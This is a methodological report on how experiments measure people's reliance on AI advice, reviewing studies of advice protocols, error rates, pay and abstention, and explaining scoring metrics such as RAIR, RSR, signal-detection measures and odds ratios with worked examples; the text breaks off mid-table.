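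Fogliato and colleagues compared the two protocols. Eleven radiologists (the one-stage group) saw the AI's findings together with the dog's X-ray, and eight (the two-stage group) recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. Final diagnoses matched the AI 91% of the time in the one-stage group and 89% in the two-stage group. The gap looks small because most of the 33 abnormalities were absent from most dogs, and everyone agreed that they were absent. When the AI flagged an abnormality, the one-stage group reported it 71% of the time and the two-stage group 65%.

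The one-stage group followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. On the abnormalities with the most reliable labels, they were correct 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the two-stage group. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66%. With 19 participants these differences are uncertain, but they are in the same direction as those in the meal experiment.

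The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful. Fogliato and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that people find it hard to reverse a decision. This also makes it harder to compare explanations. If hardly anyone revises, RAIR will be close to zero with every explanation, and even a large difference in quality may not show.

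Keke and colleagues found the opposite effect on how much people used the AI. They gave 130 people two puzzles, with three ready-made questions they could ask ChatGPT. People without ChatGPT got 33% right, those who could ask from the start got 49%, and those who first had a chance to answer alone got 67%. The last group asked about twice as many questions as those who could ask from the start (an average of 1.33 against 0.63). They may have been more curious about the answer after struggling with a puzzle.

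ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so anyone who asked for them and copied them would have scored 100%. The result shows that making their own decision first can reduce people's under-reliance when they have to ask for advice. The experiment couldn't test whether they would have rejected wrong answers.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment for the first two defendants and the wrong one for the third. Across both experiments, the wrong assessment lowered accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgement. Because the only wrong assessment in the first experiment always came last, we don't know how people would have responded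 to a mistake at the start.

Other evidence on having people answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people answered first, while another experiment by Fogliato found no difference. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a likely trade-off in which delaying the advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

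If that is right, two-stage experiments probably underestimate how much people over-rely on products that show their answer immediately. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the rating and press a button to confirm or change it. They disagree with it just 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. An experiment that had officials write down their own rating first would test a different procedure.

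The two-stage protocol suits comparisons between explanations because all groups face the same interruption. A one-stage group is worth adding when the aim is to predict behaviour in a real product. Researchers can estimate what that group's first answers would have been from people who judged the same cases without AI. This gives an average for each case but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

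Some researchers also check that participants have read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted something about a person and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and had to select the features the explanation had mentioned before making a final decision. This keeps inattentive participants out of the data, but it also makes everyone study the explanation. Thinking aloud seems to have had the same effect in the meal experiments, where it reversed people's preferences. An explanation that works only under these conditions may not work in ordinary use, where people aren't tested on it.

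### How often the AI is wrong

An experiment can only measure whether people reject wrong advice if the AI gives them enough of it. If the AI is right 86% of the time, a participant who judges 24 hotel reviews will see about three wrong verdicts. A participant who is right 55% of the time without the AI will, on average, have judged fewer than two of those reviews correctly at first. RSR counts only those cases, so one person's score will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%.

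The usual solution is a balanced sample, in which the AI is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. Schemmer and colleagues used one in the original hotel-review experiment, and so did Haduong and Smith, with 12 right and 12 wrong verdicts from a model that was about 86% accurate. A balanced sample supplies more errors, and it also keeps people from raising their accuracy just by deferring to the AI, because accepting all its advice gives 50% accuracy. If accuracy goes up, people must be telling right advice from wrong to some extent.

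The disadvantage of a balanced sample is that it misrepresents the real system's accuracy. Suppose a participant accepts 80% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones. With only two possible answers, their accuracy in the balanced sample is 70%, which beats the AI's 50% and looks like complementary performance. With the real system, which is right 86% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 60%, or about 77%, which is nearly nine points worse than accepting every verdict.

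Researchers can do this calculation for their own results and report both figures. It assumes that people would accept advice at the same rates if errors were rarer, but someone who has seen no mistakes for an hour may stop looking for them. Telling participants that the AI is 86% accurate and then showing them a sample in which half its advice is wrong would be misleading. Haduong and Smith didn't disclose the AI's accuracy, to avoid biasing people's view of the advice. They also gave no feedback after the two practice reviews, so that trust in the AI would stay constant.

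People can also respond very differently to two AIs that are right equally often. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. Everyone used two models in random order, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue. This class imbalance made the second model diagnose dengue too often. For each model, the researchers picked 30 cases it had got right and 30 it had got wrong, so participants saw the same accuracy from both.

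With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. Participants kept more of their correct answers but rarely accepted corrections. Someone who looked only at RSR would conclude that the biased model improved reliance. Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the model, even when it was right.

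The instructions told participants that dengue was "very rare" in Europe, with six locally acquired cases. Yet the study's cases included as much dengue as cold or flu for one model, and more for the other. A participant who believed the instructions and avoided diagnosing dengue would often have been marked wrong. Part of the drop in RAIR may therefore come from participants rejecting diagnoses that the researchers had given them good reason to reject.

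Von Felten and colleagues also found that participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, changed as the session went on. Participants diagnosed dengue more and more often with the dengue-heavy model, and less often with the balanced model. Earlier advice therefore affects first answers, so they are not a pure record of what people would do without AI. Comparing first answers from early and late in the session, or with those of a group without AI, will show whether this has happened.

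Strong models make few errors, so it is hard to collect enough cases where the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time and people alone get 60% of its errors right, each participant would have to judge about 333 cases to supply ten for RSR. One solution is to test only the cases where the model is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment that analysed only cases where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. People tended to over-rely on the model when they saw its judgement with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning.

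*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test on 122 low-confidence items. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. This kind of sample is realistic if a company plans to send only uncertain cases to human reviewers, but it leaves out the model's confident errors, which are probably the hardest to catch.

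Another solution is to find questions that a model gets wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Few people write about such details online, so language models tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong, though stronger models often got the same questions right. In the first experiment, the live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers showed its saved answers in the later experiments.

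Researchers can also invent the errors, as Buçinca and colleagues did. This lets them control how many errors there are and how easy they are to spot, but the explanations have to be wrong in the way a real system's would be. If the invented explanations are clumsier than real ones, participants will seem better at catching errors than they would be with a real system.

### Participants and pay

Most studies use online workers because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Raees and Papangelis found that half of the 22 studies acknowledged this as a limitation, and that nearly half used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. An expert may know enough to catch errors that a novice can't, but may also be less willing to revise, as the veterinary radiologists were. Results from novices are therefore a poor guide to experts, who may rely on AI more or less appropriately than novices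 do.

Novices differ from each other too. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant change. An average over both groups hides how little the second group gained.

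Researchers usually exclude inattentive participants, and the rule they use can distort a comparison. Keke and colleagues removed three of their 150 participants for failing an attention check and 17 for inconsistent answers, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had not. This left 50 people in the group without ChatGPT and 41 and 39 in the two groups with it, so almost everyone removed probably had access to ChatGPT. If careless people were removed from the groups with ChatGPT but stayed in the group without it, this would explain some of the difference in scores.

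Pay also affects reliance. Many studies offer a bonus for each correct answer, which may encourage people to copy an AI that is usually right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that common payment schemes are one cause of over-reliance, and reports that a different scheme significantly reduced it in an experiment with 180 people.

Raising the stakes doesn't reliably improve reliance. Haduong and Smith's 302 participants earned 50 cents for every correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in another they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The researchers expected the penalty to improve reliance, but the results were mixed. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the penalty lowered RAIR by 5% and RSR by 8%. The time limit lowered both scores significantly in that group, probably because people rushed, taking about 20 seconds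 per review instead of 30.

The penalty may have been a poor motivator because participants couldn't avoid it by declining. Someone who guesses loses 15 cents on average under this scheme.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

Most reliance experiments force participants to choose an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone was asked the same six film questions, and some could get advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

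| Experiment | People | How the advice appeared | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, saved answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, saved answers | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, saved answers | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

Without money at stake, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2%. So some people with AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

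In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. People with AI asked for advice less often when money was at stake, and they got more questions right (16% instead of 11% in the third experiment). They still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without AI. On those figures, they lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

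A forced-choice experiment would miss most of this, because people who would have declined to answer have to guess. Offering "I don't know" as an option complicates the scoring, because RAIR and RSR assume that a first answer is either right or wrong. Researchers should decide in advance how to treat "I don't know" answers. The simplest method is to report separately how often people switch from "I don't know" to following correct advice and to following wrong advice.

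Additional questions in an experiment can affect how often people decline to answer. Participants without AI declined much less often in the second experiment than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after each question encouraged people to guess.

The size of the effect warrants caution. The researchers counted blank and random entries as declining, so part of the gap may come from unmotivated participants who left a question blank when they had no AI and copied its answer when they did. More importantly, they didn't test an AI that is usually right. Taking such an AI's advice instead of saying "I don't know" would often be sensible, and we don't know whether people would still decline on the questions it gets wrong.

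Whether participants asked for the advice or it appeared automatically made little difference, but other behaviour may depend on this more. In the event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people copied the AI's advice word for word in twice as many responses when they had chosen to get it as when they had no choice. These were separate studies, so their participants may have differed in other ways. Even so, researchers should at least present advice the same way as the product they want to learn about.

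### Language models in place of participants

Researchers can simulate the AI adviser, and some now also replace the human participants with language models. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The same models had written explanations of the forecasts. Across five experiments, they made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks.

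The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the experiments. In one, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the explanation of a different week. Their confidence was slightly higher with either explanation than with none (3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, against 3.81). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having any text raised confidence, whatever it said, but the increase for the explanations of a different week was not quite statistically significant.

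In another experiment, the researchers corrupted past consumption figures to make some forecasts unreliable, then asked the models which forecasts to trust. The models caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. Explanations also raised the share of reliable forecasts they accepted from 95% to 98%. Much of this change seems to have happened because the explanations made the models more willing to call any forecast reliable.

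Experiments like this take few resources and can reveal problems before anyone recruits participants. They can show that an explanation sounds as confident about bad data as about good data, or that a capable reader can do the task without it. The second problem could well apply here, because the models already had the figures that the explanations put into words.

The models' judgements can't show how often people would accept wrong advice, because people get tired, skip text, want to finish and know things about their own electricity bills. The 2,730 judgements also come from two models rather than thousands of individuals, so they don't show how much people vary. Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as analogues of human behaviour. They think people would probably be even more susceptible to fluent text, but this is an untested guess.

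Language models can be unreliable even at simpler parts of the work. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check which participants' answers amounted to "I don't know". Both models did this too poorly to be useful, so the researchers relied on their own coding of the answers.

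## Scoring how people accept and reject AI advice

In a two-stage experiment, researchers learn whether the participant's first answer, the AI's advice, and the participant's final answer were each right, which makes eight possible combinations per case. The table gives each combination a three-digit code in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 means the participant was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the participant's final answer was right.

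| Code | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Role in RAIR and RSR | Dominance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | none | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | none | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance | lowers RAIR | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | Appropriate reliance | raises RAIR | Beneficial over-reliance |
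| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | lowers RSR | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | raises RSR | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | Under-reliance | none | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | right | right | right | Appropriate reliance | none | Beneficial reliance |

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the three sets of labels in this way. Two combinations are labeled over-reliance under the traditional scheme, but the person gave up a right answer only in 100.

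The dominance labels come from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), a study of how strongly an AI can sway human judgement. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" describe whether the final answer was right. In these labels, "over-reliance" means swapping one's own answer for the AI's, even when the swap corrects a mistake, and "under-reliance" means abandoning an answer that the AI supported. A doctor who first misses a diagnosis and then accepts the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the rest of this report calls appropriate reliance.

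### The two formulas

RAIR and RSR use only the four cases in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, started out right. RAIR is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right, and RSR is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. If n stands for the number of cases with a given code:

RAIR = n₀₁₁ / (n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀)

RSR = n₁₀₁ / (n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀)

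Both scores run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues label the denominator CA (correct advice) in the RAIR formula and IA (incorrect advice) in the RSR formula.

Schemmer and colleagues drop the other four cases, in which the AI only confirms the person's first answer. If the person keeps that answer, it isn't clear whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they abandon it, they followed neither the advice nor their first judgement, and the researchers doubt that this should be called reliance. When the person and the AI both start with a wrong answer and the person then reaches the right one, the researchers would call it collaboration.

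### One task, three groups

Suppose a group of people answers 200 yes-or-no questions. Their first answers are right in 120 cases (60%), and the AI is right in 140 (70%). If the people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, both are right in 84 cases, only the AI is right in 56, only the person is right in 36, and both are wrong in 24. RAIR is calculated from the 56 cases and RSR from the 36.

Now suppose that three such groups give the same first answers. The first group then sees only the AI's advice. The second also reads a persuasive explanation, which is equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong. The third sees the advice with an informative explanation, which looks different when the advice is wrong, like the photographs of fries that revealed the AI's mistake about the churros. Nobody changes an answer that the AI has confirmed.

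| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 56) | 28 | 42 | 42 |
| Kept a right answer (of 36) | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Final accuracy | 69.5% | 72% | 76.5% |

The first group got 139 of 200 cases right, the sum of the 84 cases that both got right, the 28 switches, and the 27 kept answers.

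The persuasive explanation looks like a success if we check only RAIR and accuracy. It raised the group's accuracy above the AI's own 70%, which the group with advice alone narrowly missed, so the group reached the state of appropriate reliance. But its members were no better at telling right advice from wrong, because they switched to the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong.

### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

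The row RAIR + RSR − 1 measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements will on average have a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. Someone who always switches has 1 and 0, and someone who never switches has 0 and 1. Each pair sums to 1, so subtracting 1 gives an average score of zero for anyone who can't discriminate at all. A person who always makes the right choice scores 1.

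Signal detection theory uses the same arithmetic to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a blip is an aircraft. The hit rate is the share of real aircraft the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other blips the operator mistakes for aircraft. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) mention in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers have also used the theory to study how people detect AI errors.

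When a person's initial answer disagrees with the AI's advice, switching to right advice counts as a hit, and switching to wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The hit rate is then RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is RAIR + RSR − 1.

The persuasive explanation raised the hit rate from 0.50 to 0.75 and the false-alarm rate from 0.25 to 0.50. Both rose equally, so acceptance tendency increased and discrimination did not change. The informative explanation also raised the hit rate to 0.75 but left the false-alarm rate at 0.25. The average of the two rates, a simple measure of acceptance tendency, is 0.375 with advice alone, 0.625 with the persuasive explanation and 0.50 with the informative one. The increase with the informative explanation came entirely from cases where people should have switched.

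Signal detection theory usually measures discrimination with d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is, that right advice seems sounder on average, and that the person accepts any advice whose impression passes some threshold. The value of d′ is the gap between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. In the example, d′ is 0.67 for the first two groups and 1.35 for the third, which ranks them the same way as the simpler score.

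RAIR + RSR − 1 and d′ can disagree when people accept or reject nearly everything. A very lenient person with the same d′ of 0.67 might accept 95% of right advice and 83% of wrong advice. Their RAIR + RSR − 1 is only 0.12, although according to the theory they discriminate as well as the first two groups. Computing both measures is useful when two groups differ greatly in how much advice they accept.

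The original hotel-review experiment shows why neither score means much alone. Without highlights, participants had an average RAIR of 30% and RSR of 72%, which means they switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They were reluctant to switch at all and barely distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

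With the highlights, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR fell to 69%, a drop that was not statistically significant. People now switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so RAIR + RSR − 1 rose from about 0.01 to 0.08. The highlights may have helped a little, but a statistical test is needed to tell whether a gap this small is more than noise. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have been accepting more advice, because then RSR would have fallen significantly too. With 16 reviews per person, however, a small drop could easily go undetected, and RAIR may well have risen partly because people accepted more advice overall.

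### The same scores with a less accurate AI

Suppose the AI in the worked example is right in only 100 of the 200 cases, and the people behave exactly as before. The AI and the person are now both right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 40, only the person in 60, and neither in 40.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
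| RSR | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, AI right in 70% of cases | 69.5% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, AI right in 50% of cases | 62.5% | 60% | 67.5% |

The persuasive explanation now lowers people's accuracy back to 60%, the same as before they saw the AI's advice. The informative explanation still helps.

Counting cases shows why. With the better AI, the persuasive text leads to 14 more right switches and 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of 5 right answers. With the worse AI, it leads to 10 more right switches and 15 more wrong ones, a net loss of 5. An equal rise in the hit rate and the false-alarm rate helps if there are more cases where only the AI is right than cases where only the person is. This is true whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, because cases that both get right add equally to the two totals.

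So the same explanation can help a novice and hurt an expert. If people's first answers were right 80% of the time, the AI were right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the same switching rates would give 81% accuracy with advice alone and 78.5% with the persuasive text.

As long as people don't change answers that the AI has confirmed, we can work out final accuracy from the scores:

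accuracy = (cases both got right + RAIR × CA + RSR × IA) / all cases

Schemmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to say when a person with the AI beats the AI alone:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

The left side is the number of AI errors the person avoids, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the person doesn't adopt. With advice alone and the 70% AI, these are 27 and 28, so the group gets one fewer case right than the AI. They are 18 and 14 with the persuasive explanation, and 27 and 14 with the informative one.

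A study therefore has to report the AI's accuracy in the sample along with both scores, because the same RAIR of 0.75 and RSR of 0.50 went with an improvement for one AI and a decline for the other. The accuracy of people's first answers matters for the same reason. The number of cases in each of the eight rows is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can compute everything else from it.

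Final accuracy can't replace the two scores. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its advice at random, and so score 50%. One intervention makes them accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them accept 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct. Both raise accuracy to 60%, but the first group has become better at telling good advice from bad, while the second has only become more compliant.

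### What the older measures miss

Accuracy is still the most common measure, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Agreement fraction, switch fraction and under-reliance each appeared in eight, and accuracy after initial disagreement appeared in five. The table applies the older measures to the three groups from the worked example, with the AI right in 70% of cases.

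| Measure | Definition | Advice alone | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 72.5% | 84% | 79.5% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 40% | 65% | 55% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers, out of all initial disagreements | 60% | 65% | 75% |
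| Over-reliance rate | Final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| Under-reliance rate | Final answers that reject right advice, out of all right advice | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Agreement fraction mostly measures how often people would have given the AI's answer anyway. With advice alone, the final answers matched the AI's in 145 cases, but 108 of those matched before anyone saw the advice. Switch fraction leaves out those 108 and counts only changes of mind. It doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the persuasive explanation gets the highest figure.

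Accuracy after initial disagreement accounts for whether the final answer was right, but it combines correct switches to the AI's answer with correct refusals to switch. It rose from 60% to 65% with the persuasive explanation, although people had not become any better at judging advice. If the AI were right half the time, the same explanation would lower it from 65% to 60%.

The over-reliance rate includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Of the 33 wrong recommendations that the first group ended up agreeing with, people had already made the same mistake in 24 cases and switched from a right answer in only nine. This is why the over-reliance rate is 55% even though RSR is fairly high at 0.75.

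Papers also disagree on what to divide by. The nine cases are 25% of those where only the person was right, which is 1 − RSR. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides them by all 92 initial disagreements, which gives 10%. Depending on the paper, the same behaviour could be 55%, 25% or 10% over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. By that definition, the first group over-relies slightly, since it agrees with 72.5% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time.

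In a one-stage experiment, researchers have no first answers and have to make do with the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this set-up because many real decisions involve no independent judgement before the AI's recommendation appears. They compare people's accuracy with what they would score if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong:

accuracy without discrimination = A × AI's accuracy + (1 − A) × (1 − AI's accuracy)

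Here A is the share of advice that people accept. In a yes-or-no task, someone who accepted a random 72.5% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time would score 59%. The group with advice alone scored 69.5%. The gap of about 10 points is evidence that they can in some sense tell right advice from wrong, but much of it comes from what they knew before seeing the advice.

This can affect comparisons between explanations. People end up agreeing with right advice more often than with wrong advice, by 25 percentage points with advice alone, 20 with the persuasive explanation and 35 with the informative one. In a one-stage study, the persuasive explanation would therefore appear to make people slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, while in a two-stage study it would appear to make no difference. Both results are valid, because the one-stage figure describes how well people's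 knowledge and the AI's advice work together, while RAIR and RSR describe how people handle a disagreement.

### Measuring dominance with odds ratios

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a harmful side of dominance, automation bias, from a helpful one, algorithm appreciation. Casolin and colleagues give the formulas for two scores based on this idea. If N is the number of all cases:

automation bias = n₁₀₀ / (N − n₁₀₀) × (N − n₁₀₁) / n₁₀₁

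algorithmic aversion = n₀₁₀ / (N − n₀₁₀) × (N − n₀₁₁) / n₀₁₁

These are odds ratios, which compare how likely two outcomes are. Automation bias above 1 means people gave up right answers on the AI's advice more often than they kept them. Algorithmic aversion above 1 means people kept wrong answers more often than they accepted the AI's correction.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
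|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Algorithmic aversion | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The pattern is the same as with RSR and RAIR. When N is large, automation bias is close to (1 − RSR) / RSR, so it gives almost the same information on another scale.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi, Cabitza and colleagues (2026) prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR. They argue that conditional rates like these, which are computed from only part of the data (here 56 and 36 of the 200 cases), are harder to interpret and less precise. The rates do lose precision, but so do the odds ratios, because they too depend on a handful of switches and refusals. A conditional rate is also the natural answer to a question such as "how often do people give up a right answer when the AI is wrong?"

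Their objection to "appropriateness of reliance" is weaker because they describe it as a score that is 1 when RAIR and RSR are both perfect and 0 otherwise. Such a score would be useless for comparing systems, but Schemmer and colleagues define the term as the pair of scores and call the perfect pair a theoretical goal.

The dominance scores are good at showing large imbalances that agreement rates hide. Campagner and colleagues applied theirs to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI was as high as 81%, but the second score, which they call self-anchoring bias, was 6.94 for the MRI scans. Clinicians who had misread a scan kept their wrong reading several times as often as they accepted the AI's correct one.

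The counts don't support everything the scores' names imply. Campagner and colleagues link each of the eight combinations to a cognitive bias that may encourage it, such as automation bias for 100, but three answers don't show why someone changed their mind. In the worked example, the AI was right in 56 of the 92 disagreements, or 61%. Someone who knew this and had no way to judge individual cases would do best to switch to the AI's answer every time. Their RSR would be zero and their automation bias infinite, although they had made a sensible choice. Researchers need a rational benchmark to divide the shortfall in performance into discrimination loss, from failing to tell good advice from bad, and reliance loss, from accepting too much or too little advice.

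### What RAIR and RSR leave out

In the worked example, the person and the AI were both wrong in 24 cases, which RAIR and RSR leave out. An explanation might still help in these cases. A reader who sees that the AI called a review fake because of the word "husband" could start to doubt their own verdict of "fake". If readers corrected their answers in six of the 24 cases, accuracy would rise by three points, but RAIR and RSR would stay the same. A bad explanation of a right answer could also talk people out of an answer they had got right, and the scores would miss that too.

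Campagner and colleagues measure the first problem with the error rate in agreement. This is the share of agreements between the person and the AI in which both are wrong. It is 23% with advice alone, 25% with the persuasive explanation and 21% with the informative one. Like the over-reliance rate, it doesn't separate errors that the AI caused from errors that it failed to prevent, so it is best to report it alongside RSR.

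**Confidence.** Advice can change how sure people are without changing their answer. Someone who keeps a wrong answer but becomes doubtful may ask a colleague, and someone whose mistake the AI has confirmed may stop checking. Campagner and colleagues count such changes as part of an AI's influence. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. They report that confidence rose more with the highlights, and that people with larger rises had a higher RAIR but not a higher RSR. However, their averages show the opposite effect of highlights, with confidence rising 0.19 points without them and 0.06 with them, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

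**Severity of errors.** RAIR treats all missed corrections alike. Suppose two radiologists each initially misjudge 40 scans that the AI gets right, missing a tumour in 20 and seeing one that isn't there in the other 20. One radiologist accepts the AI's correction only when it points to a missed tumour, and the other only when it rules a tumour out. Both have a RAIR of 0.50, but the first is left with 20 false alarms and the second with 20 missed tumours. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the second radiologist's remaining errors do ten times as much harm.

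Experimenters often avoid the problem by penalizing all errors equally, as Haduong and Smith did when they deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. When some errors are worse than others, researchers can compute RAIR and RSR separately for each kind of advice, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". They should also expect sensible people to accept one kind more readily than the other.

An AI can give correct advice with an incorrect explanation, or incorrect advice with an explanation that seems sound. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of RAIR and RSR that also records whether the explanation was correct. Without this record, researchers can't tell whether people rejected correct advice because they failed to recognize that it was correct or because its explanation was wrong.

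With more than two options, a person and an AI who disagree can both be wrong. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. If a person picks A, the AI suggests B and the correct answer is C, switching to B shows a readiness to follow the AI whether or not it is right. The case counts towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR.

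The labels also become less exact. He and colleagues use "negative AI reliance" for a case in which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong. But the person may have moved to a third option that the AI never suggested. The advice may have provoked that mistake, but the person didn't follow it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording the answers as well as whether they were right.

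**Numerical answers.** An estimate of a distance or a price is rarely just right or wrong, so the eight combinations don't apply. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by how far the advice was from that estimate. In the earlier example of the two cities (a guess of 300 km, advice of 400 km and a final answer of 330 km), it is 0.3.

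Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether people were right to follow the advice. If the true distance is 320 km, moving to 330 km halved the person's error, and adopting the advice completely would have quadrupled it. If the true distance is 400 km, they should have adopted the advice completely. The weight is 0.3 in both cases, so researchers also have to compare the errors before and after the advice.

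Campagner and colleagues explain that a negative weight means the person discarded the advice, but the version of the formula they print uses absolute differences, so it can't produce one. With that version, someone who reacts to advice of 400 by lowering their guess from 300 to 270 gets 0.3, the same as the person who moved towards it. Keeping the plus and minus signs gives −0.3. When the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out, much as RAIR and RSR leave out advice that only confirms what the person already thought.

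## Analysing the results of a study

In the hotel-review experiment, the word highlights raised RAIR and barely changed RSR, which is roughly what a good explanation should do. To tell whether the highlights improved anyone's judgement, we need to know how much of the change was due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues published enough figures for readers to check most of their conclusions, so their experiment is a good worked example.

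### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and excluded one who failed a check. Of the rest, 100 saw only the AI's verdicts and 99 also saw highlighted words. Everyone practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 without it. The AI was right about four of the genuine reviews and four of the fake ones, and wrong about the other eight. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment.

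| | Verdict alone | Verdict with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
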